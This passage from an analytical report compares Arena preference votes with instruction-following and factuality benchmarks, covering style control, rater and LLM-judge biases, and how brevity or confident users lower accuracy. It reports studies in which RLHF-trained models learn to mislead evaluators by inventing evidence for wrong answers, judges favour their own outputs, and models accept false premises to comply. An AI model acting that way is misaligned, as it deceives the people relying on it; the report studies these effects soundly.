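and tried values of α from 0 to 1. On everyday programming tasks, the composite matched the ratings best with a weight of 40% on instructions when they used Pearson's correlation, and 70% when they used Spearman's. Both mixtures were clearly better than either score alone.

Some improvement was inevitable, because the researchers chose the weight that fitted these models best and could have used either score alone. The weights apply to raw percentages, and instruction scores varied more (about 65% to 89%) than correctness scores (38% to 53%), so a 40% weight on instruction scores gave the two roughly equal influence.

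The result also depended on the kind of programming. For everyday tasks, the instruction score alone correlated more strongly with the ratings than the correctness score alone, with a Spearman correlation more than 0.1 higher. For contest problems, correctness was the better predictor. This makes sense if people want code they can read and maintain for practical tasks but mainly want a working solution for contest problems.

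However, the instructions came from Zhong and colleagues, not from Arena's users. A model that can keep functions short when asked may also write tidier code without being asked, and voters could be responding to the tidier code. The study supports a connection between compliance and preference, but it doesn't show that voters check whether a model followed their instructions.

### Preference and factuality

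MixEval is the closest thing to a factuality test in the data from Liu and colleagues. It matches real user queries to similar questions from older benchmarks and checks each model's answers against stored ones. Many of these questions test reasoning or academic knowledge, so MixEval's correlation of 0.816 with Arena reflects correctness in general rather than factuality specifically. Averaging MixEval's ranks with IFEval's gave a correlation of 0.900, slightly lower than IFEval's alone, so adding a test of correctness didn't help predict Arena votes.

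Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, compared Arena ratings with more specific abilities. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks, used factor analysis to reduce the results to eight "skills", and had language models name each skill after the tasks that loaded most heavily on it. Thirteen of the models also had Arena ratings. These are the Spearman correlations for the skills closest to this comparison:

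| Skill | Examples of tasks | Correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized knowledge | Medical exam questions, school science questions | 0.65 |
| Instruction following and generation | TruthfulQA with free-form answers | 0.25 |
| Precision and fidelity | Summaries faithful to a long document, mathematics | 0.12 |

Maimon and colleagues interpret this as a preference for confident recall over precision that takes effort to check. The hypothesis is reasonable and fits the difference between recall and grounding in FACTS. A reader may recognize a familiar fact but is less likely to compare a summary with its source line by line.

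But 13 models are too few to establish this. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.1 to 0.9 for specialized knowledge and −0.5 to 0.6 for precision and fidelity, so the true correlations could be the same. The reported p-values are smaller than these correlations would produce with 13 models. The "precision and fidelity" score also partly measures mathematics, so it is a weak substitute for a grounding test.

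Individual tasks had much higher correlations, up to 0.97 for HotpotQA, which asks factual questions that require combining information from two Wikipedia articles. The highest of 44 correlations would usually be lower on new models, but chance alone would very rarely produce one this high with 13 models. A simple average of all 44 task scores correlated with Arena at about 0.86, compared with 0.73 for the average of the eight skills. So people tended to prefer the models that answered more questions correctly, even if the results for the separate skills are unclear.

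*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compares 160 automatic benchmark scores with human ratings that Meta collected before Arena became the standard. On a scale from 1 to 7, 2,104 paid annotators compared answers from Llama 2 Chat models with answers from GPT-3.5 on more than 11,000 single prompts and 2,000 longer conversations.

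Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly and positively with the ratings. Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which ask factual questions, were among the best predictors. One of the highest correlations was for a test of whether a model follows an instruction that goes against its usual habits, such as an instruction to repeat a sentence without correcting it.

However, models that scored higher on most benchmarks got lower ratings on "adversarial dishonesty" prompts. Ratings for open question answering were unrelated to scores on most benchmarks, which surprised the researchers because some of the benchmarks test exactly that.

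The study by Schaeffer and colleagues has thousands of judgments but only four Llama 2 models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Two unrelated rankings of four models will match perfectly one time in 24. The study compared 160 benchmark scores with 55 sets of ratings, which makes 8,800 pairs, so chance would produce about 370 perfect matches if all the pairs were unrelated. The four models also differ mainly in size, so any two tests on which larger models do better will agree. The results are therefore better evidence that people preferred the larger models than that they preferred the more factual ones.

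Whether preference agrees with factuality also depends on the factuality metric. In late 2026, the two Gemini 4 models at the top of Arena also had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. Claude Fable 5.2, eighth on Arena, had a far higher hallucination rate but led on accuracy. Arena's order for these three models therefore matches their hallucination rates but not their accuracy. Three models are far too few to calculate a meaningful correlation, but they show that a correlation between preference and factuality can be interpreted only if the factuality metric is specified.

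The same problem appeared in the launch results for AA-Omniscience, where Jackson and colleagues found models with every combination of high or low accuracy and high or low reliability. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash were in the top ten for accuracy but had high hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude Haiku 4.5 were less accurate but guessed less often. Voters who like confident answers could rank these four models in the opposite order from voters who hate being misled.

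### Instruction following and factuality

The correlation between IFEval and MixEval is 0.81 across all 23 models but 0.15 in the top ten. The 0.81 mostly reflects the difference between strong and weak models. The 0.15 is consistent with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one.

The negative correlation that Sha and Zhao found between IFEval and MMLU-Pro came from a subset of models that may not be typical.

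None of these comparisons uses a dedicated factuality benchmark. Seven models appear in both SWE-IF and Google's FACTS suite, which allows a small comparison. The table shows how often each model followed all five style instructions on everyday programming tasks, along with its FACTS ranks among the seven. The comparison is this report's own calculation from the two datasets.

| Model | Followed all five instructions | Grounding rank | Recall rank |
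|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43.2% | 5 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 41.3% | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.3% | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 34.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.7% | 2 | 5 |

Instruction following has a Spearman correlation of −0.50 with grounding and −0.04 with recall. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would have a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.50 about a quarter of the time. Scoring models on how often they follow a single instruction, rather than all five, weakens the correlation with grounding to −0.25. The instruction-following test also concerns code, and a model that formats Python as instructed may not follow instructions as closely in an essay.

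Still, these seven models do not show the strong agreement found in the 23 older models. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first on both parts of FACTS but fifth at instruction following, while o4-mini ranks second at instruction following but close to last on both parts of FACTS. Instruction-following scores would therefore be very little help in choosing among these models for factual work.

Whether IFBench and AA-Omniscience rank two models in the same order can also depend on which AA-Omniscience metric is used. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 on both IFBench and AA-Omniscience accuracy, but its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was much higher.

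### Agreement across benchmarks in general

Language model benchmarks usually agree with each other, so a correlation of 0.8 or 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds. Epoch AI calculated Spearman correlations between 17 benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and other abilities, and found a median of 0.73. Its summary gives a median of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, but its description of the method reverses these two numbers. If the summary is right, a coding test predicts the ranking on a mathematics test nearly as well as another mathematics test would.

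Some pairs had only five models in common, and the release dates covered several years, so individual correlations in the matrix are unreliable. The median is more useful as a rough baseline. IFEval's correlation with Arena was well above the median, and MixEval's was slightly above it. In FACTS, recall and grounding had a correlation of about 0.28, far below the median, even though both test factuality.

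Epoch AI also combines the benchmarks into one index of general capability. The median correlation between the index and its component benchmarks is 0.90, and the lowest is 0.46. Each benchmark contributes to the index, which raises these correlations, so even 0.46 overstates how closely that benchmark agrees with the rest.

Although overall agreement is high, some kinds of factuality score rank models differently. Jackson and colleagues compared net scores on AA-Omniscience with Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which then combined ten benchmarks, including IFBench. MiniMax-M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but had poor net scores because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B, an old model by then, was well behind the leaders on general tasks but had one of the better net scores.

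### One factor, three or eight

Factor analysis can test whether a single general capability explains these patterns. Three recent studies reached what look like incompatible answers.

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Variance explained | Included from the three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 general benchmarks | 1 | 75% | IFBench |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 language tasks | 8 | About 85% | TruthfulQA and other factual questions |
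| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 8 safety benchmarks | 3 | 77% | TruthfulQA |

The strongest evidence for one general factor comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, in which Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed scores published by Artificial Analysis. All ten benchmarks loaded above 0.76 on the factor. The highest loading was 0.943, for a set of graduate-level science questions, and IFBench's was 0.861.

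With that loading, the general factor explains about 74% of the variation in IFBench scores. The other 26% is noise or something specific to IFBench, such as whether a developer trained its models on similar constraints. That share is large enough for the Claude models to do well on most of the ten benchmarks and badly on IFBench. The factor predicts a correlation of about 0.71 between IFBench and MMLU-Pro.

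The ten benchmarks included several tests of academic knowledge but no human votes and no test that scores guessing separately from knowing. The analysis therefore supports a strong connection between following constraints and general capability, but it can't show whether preference or a low hallucination rate belongs to the same factor.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. TruthfulQA shared the truthfulness factor with Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should refuse. The truthfulness factor had a correlation of 0.01 with refusal strictness, so how readily a model refuses harmful requests barely predicts how it does on TruthfulQA.

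A single factor was unlikely to fit these eight benchmarks, because models score well on some by refusing harmful requests and on another by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Making a model stricter tends to raise its scores on the first kind and lower its score on the other, and the correlations between them ranged from −0.67 to −0.77. If these scores mostly measure how cautious a developer wanted its model to be, general capability can't raise both. Abstention on factual questions may work similarly, since developers can also make a model more or less willing to guess.

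The eight factors that Maimon and colleagues found are easier to reconcile with a single general factor. They treat the factors as uncorrelated and look for a solution in which each task depends mainly on a few of them, which spreads any general capability across several factors. They also kept enough factors to explain 85% of the variation, while Haznitrama and colleagues kept only factors stronger than those found in random data, which left one.

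The 44 tasks, many of them similar, also had more variation for extra factors to capture. Nine came from GLUE, an older collection of short language exercises, and summarization and reading tasks formed a factor of their own. Such groups are unlikely to appear among ten benchmarks chosen as standard measures of overall ability.

The evidence that truthfulness belongs with instruction following is limited. TruthfulQA was in the group that the language models named "truthful instruction generation", but "instruction following" here means giving open-ended answers to questions. None of the 44 tasks checks explicit constraints as IFEval does, so the result doesn't show that models which obey word limits are more truthful. In the safety study, TruthfulQA was placed next to a refusal test instead, partly because the study compared it with different tests.

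Agreement also depends on which models are compared. Kearns found that a dominant factor in public leaderboard results disappeared once the analysis accounted separately for parameter count. The general factor in the 156 models could also partly reflect their size.

None of the three analyses combined a constraint test, human votes and a dedicated factuality test for the same models. Maimon and colleagues came closest, but they used Arena's votes only as an outside check on the factors afterwards. A direct test would need all three kinds of score for at least several dozen models, with accuracy and hallucination rate entered separately. It would also need enough models of similar strength to show whether the three rankings still agree among them.

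## Biases of human voters and model judges

Arena voters can quickly see whether an answer is long, tidy and confident, but checking whether it is true usually takes a search and sometimes an expert. Voters who don't check can judge only by what they see, so a false answer can beat a true one that is presented less well. LLM judges make some of the same mistakes, and also some that human voters don't.

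### How voters miss errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran an early experiment on rater bias by varying the tone of answers. They asked five models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some answers cautious and others authoritative. Crowdworkers checked the answers for factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

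| Tone | Answers with errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers and the most in the cautious ones, the reverse of the researchers' ranking. The cautious answers were also shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between their rates of 20.3% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The gap between the researchers' rates and the crowdworkers' is much too large to be due to chance.

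The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up, but judging by the study's median hourly pay, they probably spent less than three minutes checking each pair of answers for seven kinds of error.

In another part of the study, one group used a checklist to mark errors in 900 answers, and a second group scored the same answers for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The first group also gave quality scores, and theirs reflected the errors more closely. Arena doesn't ask voters to check anything first, so its votes probably resemble the second group's scores.

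In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed 35 evaluators a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. The evaluators had three minutes to choose the correct answer, and earned $3 if they were right and $1.50 if they were wrong.

The study compared the model's arguments before and after training that rewarded it for answers people would approve. When the model was wrong, evaluators accepted its answer 41.0% of the time before training and 65.1% afterwards. When the training reward came from Arena votes, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but it made the model better at picking out or inventing evidence for wrong answers. In the first of these two experiments, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

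The test was hard because three minutes is too little time to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens properly. The model was also small and is now old. Arena's voters can take as long as they like, but they don't earn anything for being right.

Newer chatbots often cite web pages, and voters in *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) seemed to like a citation about equally whether or not it supported the claim next to it. The researchers collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models with web search. For 800 conversations, they used an LLM to check whether each cited page supported the claim. They added the number of citations of each kind to the Bradley–Terry model, and supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285, compared with 0.273 for irrelevant ones.

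Voters do notice some bad citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people were less likely to choose an answer whose citations didn't match its own list of references. They also preferred fewer citations in total. Voters can see a mismatch with the reference list in the answer itself, but they have to open a source to discover that it is irrelevant, which may explain the different results.

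Jung and colleagues found that Arena's voters also chose wrong answers on mathematics problems with complex formulas or exact calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognized fewer errors as answers became more fluent and plausible.

Some voters reject true answers for other reasons. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a conversation in which a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and considered the correct replies propaganda. Better citations or more time probably wouldn't have changed that user's vote.

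### Style control

If voters favor long, heavily formatted answers, a statistical model can estimate how much and subtract it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this correction, called style control, on Arena. It adds four differences between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model, covering length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)).

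Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, each z is one difference in style, and each γ is the effect of that difference on votes. The length difference is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

which LMSYS then rescales so that the coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Twenty extra tokens matter a lot when the other answer has 20 and hardly at all when it has 500.

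The software can separate a model's strength from its style because the same model sometimes writes the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one. If models win more often when their answers are longer, the fit attributes the extra wins to length. The strength that remains is the style-controlled rating, which predicts how often a model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

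These are the coefficients LMSYS measured:

| Difference | All four included | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Length matters far more than anything else. Lists seem important only when the analysis leaves out length, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

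If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual in such rescaling, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer beats an equally strong model about 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 rating points. If model A beats model B 60% of the time and its answers are always one standard deviation longer, it leads by about 70 points without style control. Style control reduces that lead to 27 points and A's predicted win rate to 54%.

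Style control moved several models a long way in the August 2024 rankings, in which models could share a rank:

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1st → 1st | 1st → 1st |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6th → 4th | 2nd → 1st |
| GPT-4o mini | 6th → 11th | 4th → 11th |
| Grok 2 mini | 6th → 18th | 5th → 13th |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16th → 10th | 14th → 7th |

The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini ranked level with much larger ones, apparently in part because of how they presented their answers.

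*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added controls for emoji and for emotional tone, which an LLM classified. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Emoji had almost no effect of their own. With these controls, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral tone, rose. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, 0.238.

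Voters on a second platform also favored longer answers, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for style moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and put GPT-5 Chat first.

Scale AI also controlled for loading time, because users tended to prefer answers that took longer to appear. Users may have assumed that a slow model was thinking harder. But slower models may also have given better answers in ways the other controls didn't capture, so the preference isn't necessarily a bias.

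### Correcting LLM judges, and Polyrating

AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge, has a similar correction for length. It fits a statistical model to the judge's verdicts, with the difference in length as one of the inputs, and then recalculates each model's win rate with that difference set to zero. The correction raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98.

It may seem odd that removing the reward for length brought AlpacaEval closer to voters who also reward length. The likely explanation is that the judge overdid it. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, estimated the biases of both kinds of grader in rating points, using public Arena votes and LLM verdicts from a benchmark called WildBench. Their method gives a model a separate rating for each battle:

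rating in this battle = base rating + Σ αⱼfⱼ + Σ βⱼf′ⱼ.

The α terms are biases that affect every model equally, such as the effect of length. Each β term applies to a single model and can show, for example, that the model is better at coding than its base rating suggests. The table gives the average effect of each bias.

| Feature of the answer | Human voters | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +41 | +48 |
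| Position (first or second) | +3 | +38 |
| Readability | +11 | −4 |
| Positive sentiment | +8 | 0 |
| Repetition | −5 | +9 |
| Formality | −15 | −4 |

Only 50 points separated first and tenth place on Arena at the time, so length alone could account for most of that gap. People and the LLM judge differ most in position bias. The order of the answers hardly affected people's votes but strongly affected the judge's verdicts. The two datasets have different prompts and models, so smaller differences between the columns may not mean much.

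### What style control misses and what it removes

Style control can't detect a confident falsehood. The Shackleton answer from the South Pole example has two sentences, 20 words and no formatting. A true answer could match it on all three: "Roald Amundsen led the first expedition to reach the South Pole. His weary but triumphant party arrived in December 1911." Every style difference is then essentially zero, so the correction does nothing. If voters can't tell which answer is true, each will win about half the time, with or without style control.

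Adding tone to the model doesn't solve this, because Chen and colleagues measured how cheerful answers were, whereas Hosking and colleagues changed how certain they sounded. Even with a good measure of certainty, subtracting its effect would penalize more accurate language models, whose answers can justifiably sound more certain.

The same objection applies to length. A worked solution to a mathematics problem is longer than a bare answer and often better. LMSYS acknowledges that its data are observational and that length may correlate with quality in ways its statistical model doesn't capture. If people vote for long answers because they contain more useful material, style control discounts part of what made them good. Formatting can also make an answer better, as when a recipe is easier to follow as a numbered list, so voters can have good reason to prefer it.

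Style control also uses one average coefficient for every kind of request. In Search Arena, the coefficient for length was 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for simple factual questions. Applying the average would therefore penalize longer answers to these questions too much, and probably penalize longer answers to some other requests too little. Estimating a separate coefficient for each category would help, but each estimate would be based on fewer votes.

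Randomly assigning lengths and formats to comparable answers would be a better test, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials. Until someone does, the most useful information is probably the difference between a model's ratings with and without style control. A model that falls ten places under style control gets much of its rank from long or formatted answers, and a buyer can decide whether those are desirable.

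### Votes as a measure of usefulness

Arena's founders could object that votes were never meant to be fact checks. A presentation of *Chatbot Arena* calls human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric." Miroyan and colleagues similarly take a win to mean that the answer better suited the user, who alone knows what the prompt was for, and not that it was objectively correct. When three experts judged 100 of the same comparisons, they agreed with the original user 68% of the time, excluding ties.

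This is a good defense for requests with no checkable answer, which are common. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* checked 50 conversations and found that most were about recommendations, feelings, politics or morals.

The defense is weaker when usefulness depends on truth. Only 12 of the responses in those conversations contained factual claims, but nine of them had at least one error. Two errors were about health, including one that understated pregnancy-related deaths in the United States. In two cases, the user chose the response with the most errors.

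A vote records how satisfied someone is immediately after reading. A student who copies the Shackleton answer into an essay may be satisfied with it until a teacher marks it wrong. If voters could change their votes a week later, the results might measure usefulness much better. Current votes measure fairly well how well a model communicates and how pleasant it is to use, but they are a poor measure of whether its answers can be relied on.

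### How reliability varies among LLM judges

Whether an LLM judge catches more errors than a human voter depends heavily on the task, even though the judge may have been trained on far more text than any voter has read and does not get bored.

*ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models as judges on pairs of answers in which people had already picked the better one. In one example, the task is to find the most common word in a sentence. The right answer is a bare list of the three words that tie. The wrong answer is a complete sentence with an explanation, and it gives "humans" as the most common word, appearing twice, when it appears only once.

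Two of the four datasets come from a collection called LLMBar. Its "natural" pairs are fairly ordinary, while in its "adversarial" pairs the worse answer looks attractive on the surface. The judges were right on average 80.7% of the time on the natural pairs and 60.2% on the adversarial ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 82.5% to 36.4%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so the attractive answers were misleading it. People agreed with each other on 95% of the adversarial pairs, so those pairs weren't ambiguous. Better judges did better on them, and OpenAI's o1-mini still scored 88.6%.

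The instructions given to the judge also affect its results. These are the results for GPT-4o, in percent, with a plain prompt and with the prompts from three well-known benchmarks. InstruSum consists of summaries written to specific requirements.

| Judge's prompt | LLMBar natural | LLMBar adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.5 | 84.5 | 79.8 | 81.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 94.5 | 78.8 | 83.2 | 75.4 |
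| WildBench | 95.5 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 73.7 |
| AlpacaEval | 94.0 | 70.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |

With the benchmarks' prompts, GPT-4o agreed with the human verdicts less often on every dataset except MT-Bench, whose pairs are ordinary chatbot conversations. Agreement there rose by three to four points, which could be chance with only 200 pairs, but the 14-point drop with AlpacaEval's prompt on adversarial pairs is real. A prompt that works well on ordinary conversations can evidently make the judge more likely to choose attractive wrong answers.

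Liu and colleagues also tested 25 open models as judges, using 15 procedures from earlier research. The procedure that did best on average had the judge analyze each answer separately before comparing them. It ranked only seventh when each procedure used the judge that suited it best, so no single way of prompting is best for every model.

JUDGE-BENCH covers a wider range of tasks. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with human annotators on 20 datasets. For verdicts that put answers into categories, they used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o's average was only 0.28, but it varied enormously:

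| Dataset | GPT-4o's agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|
| LLMBar natural | 0.84 |
| QAGS (is a summary consistent with its source?) | 0.72 |
| LLMBar adversarial | 0.58 |
| Topical Chat (quality of conversation) | 0.05 |
| Medical safety | 0.01 |

On QAGS, individual people agreed with the combined human verdict at 0.74, so GPT-4o was about as reliable as a person. This suggests that LLM judges can check a short summary quite well when given the source. The medical result is partly an artifact, because models often gave an explanation instead of a verdict, and the researchers replaced each missing verdict with a random one.

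On graded scales, the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, as the models do, although the expert and non-expert datasets also covered different tasks. If they are right, checking an LLM judge against crowdworkers will make it look better than it is, because both can make the same mistake.

Judges also struggle with long scientific answers. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) collected more than 20,000 votes from researchers on answers that cite scientific papers. The best LLM judge, o3, picked the researchers' choice 65.1% of the time. People often disagree about such answers too, so even a perfect judge would score well below 100%. Still, o3 was much closer to chance than the best judges were on LLMBar.

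These judges date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones are more capable, but even GPT-5 made many mistakes when it judged grounding in FACTS.

Position bias is the easiest problem to fix, because an evaluator can run every comparison twice with the answers swapped and average the results, as Liu and colleagues did. A judge's preference for its own answers is harder to fix. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on 1,200 answers to questions about medical images, half of them correct, without revealing which model had written each answer. The models tended to accept their own answers more readily than those of other models, and this preference was stronger on average when the answers were wrong. A model that produces mistaken reasoning is likely to find the same reasoning convincing when it acts as a judge.

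That experiment concerns a model's own answers. There is less evidence that judges also favor other models from the same developer, but such a bias would be unsurprising because developers often train their models on similar material. Using judges from several companies, as FACTS does, reduces the risk.

### One judge, two benchmarks

A judge's bias can make two benchmarks agree even if they test unrelated abilities. Suppose one tests grounding and the other tests creative writing, and both use a judge that gives extra points to some models because of their style. The numbers are invented:

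| Model | True grounding | True writing | Judge's bonus | Measured grounding | Measured writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 70 | 0 | 72 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 66 | 5 | 75 | 71 |
| C | 68 | 72 | 10 | 78 | 82 |
| D | 66 | 68 | 15 | 81 | 83 |

The rank correlation is 0 for the true scores but 1 for the measured scores. Anyone who saw only the measured scores would conclude that models that write well also summarize reliably. The measured grounding ranking is also the exact reverse of the true one. If an unbiased judge had graded the writing test, the measured correlation would have been 0.

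Model judges can differ a lot on the same answers. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), nine models wrote text from structured data, some of it deliberately false. A faithful text had to repeat the false data. When the data were false, one judge, Kimi K3, scored faithfulness 0.049 lower on average, and another, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, scored it 0.177 lower for the same texts. A comparison with human ratings showed that the judges themselves slightly favored texts based on true data. A grounding score can therefore partly reflect whether the judge treats the document as true.

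AlpacaEval 2 and the first version of Arena-Hard both used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, so some of the agreement between them may come from its biases.

No published study seems to have measured how much of the agreement between real leaderboards comes from a shared judge. A simple test would be to regrade one of two benchmarks that share a judge with a different one. A drop in their correlation would suggest that the shared judge had inflated it. The effect may often be small, since changing the judge in *ComplexIF* hardly changed the order of the models. Because overrating every model equally leaves the ranking unchanged, the false agreement comes from overrating particular models, which a comparison of average scores can't reveal.

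## When doing what the user asks makes the answer less true

Rankings can also differ because of the prompt. For some requests, doing what the user wants makes a model's answer less accurate.

Doing what the user asks can make an answer less true when the prompt contains a false premise. No reason given in answer to "Why did Robert Falcon Scott turn back before reaching the South Pole in 1912?" can be true, because Scott did reach the Pole. A truthful answer has to reject the premise. A length limit makes that harder, since an invented reason fits in a few words while a correction has to identify the mistake and often explain it. Users can also press the model to agree with them by sounding certain or telling it not to argue.

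### Phare: short answers and confident users

Giskard, a company that sells software for testing AI systems, built the benchmark Phare to measure some of these effects. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, tested 17 models from eight developers in English, French and Spanish. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Phare also covers stereotypes and harmful advice, but its largest public part concerns hallucination and has four tasks:

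| Task | Public prompts | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 679 | Answer questions based on news and Wikipedia |
| Misinformation | 876 | Avoid repeating a satirical story as fact |
| Debunking | 580 | Reject or doubt a myth, conspiracy theory or pseudoscientific claim |
| Tool use | 698 | Call a software tool with the right values |

Giskard keeps about 6,000 further hallucination prompts private. Three LLM judges vote on each answer in the first three tasks, and their verdicts matched manual labels at least about 95% of the time. Programs do most of the checking in the tool-use task, where models tended to make up a value when the user left one out.

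In the brevity experiment, the researchers gave models the misinformation questions with either a neutral system prompt or one asking for a short answer. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. The story is satire, but one model named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the two countries' leaders. Asking for short answers lowered resistance to misinformation by up to 20%, and the effect was statistically significant in 11 of the 17 models.

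The confidence experiment varied the phrasing of claims in the debunking task, from the tentative "Could it be true that..." to the confident "I firmly believe that...". Confident phrasing lowered debunking accuracy by 15% in the most affected model, and the effect was significant in 10 models.

The two weaknesses often occurred in different models:

| | Brevity had a significant effect | Brevity had no significant effect |
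|---|---|---|
| **Confident tone had a significant effect** | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2, Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1, DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 Max, DeepSeek V3 (original) |
| **Confident tone had no significant effect** | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

All three Claude models held up with confident users but did worse when they had to be brief. With about 440 prompts per condition, the brevity test could miss a drop of roughly six points, so a finding of "no significant effect" doesn't rule out an effect.

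A bias toward long answers among the LLM judges is unlikely to explain a 20% drop under brevity instructions. Le Jeune and colleagues checked 100 verdicts by hand and found three wrong verdicts on the 50 answers written under brevity instructions and three on the other 50.

### Phare and Arena ratings

*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), the Giskard blog post that announced these results, claims that the models people prefer on Arena aren't necessarily the most resistant to hallucination. Le Jeune and colleagues plot the scores against Arena ratings and describe "weak negative correlations" for debunking, misinformation and tool use. Neither source gives a correlation coefficient, and with only 17 models, a weak negative correlation could easily be due to chance.

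Giskard has a commercial interest in showing that popular models fail, and Dora's post ends with an invitation to book a demo of its product. Giskard's research partners and funders include Google DeepMind, whose parent company's models are in the test. Others can at least repeat the work, because the prompts and code are public.

The second version of Phare weakens the claim about Arena. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that Arena ratings strongly predict resistance to hallucination overall but have almost no link to resistance to misinformation. Berenstein suggests that voters may prefer models that don't contradict them. But the same post lists misinformation among the areas where more capable models are safer, which is hard to reconcile with such a weak link. It doesn't give coefficients either.

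This version added reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They were better than other models at debunking a claim that the user stated openly, but they accepted false premises inside questions just as often. In a debunking prompt, the user asks about the claim itself, while a false premise is assumed in a question about something else. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed little or no improvement in hallucination resistance over models their developers had released about 18 months earlier.

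### Lack of room is only part of the problem

Dora attributes the brevity effect to the space a good rebuttal takes. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested something close to this with 300 requests that contain a false premise, such as a request to describe the Tesla Model S when it launched in 2008 (it launched in 2012). When given these requests on their own, most models corrected the premise at least 92% of the time. The researchers then added ordinary task language saying that the user is writing a thesis, wants about 50 words and needs no extra explanation.

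Models now went along with between 19% (Qwen3.5-Plus) and 90% (GPT-5.1) of the premises they had previously corrected. These figures overstate the risk for a single prompt, because the researchers tried up to ten wordings per premise and counted the premise as a failure if the model went along with any of them.

They also varied only the length limit, using prompts that all discouraged extra commentary. The table shows how often four of the models treated the false premise as fact.

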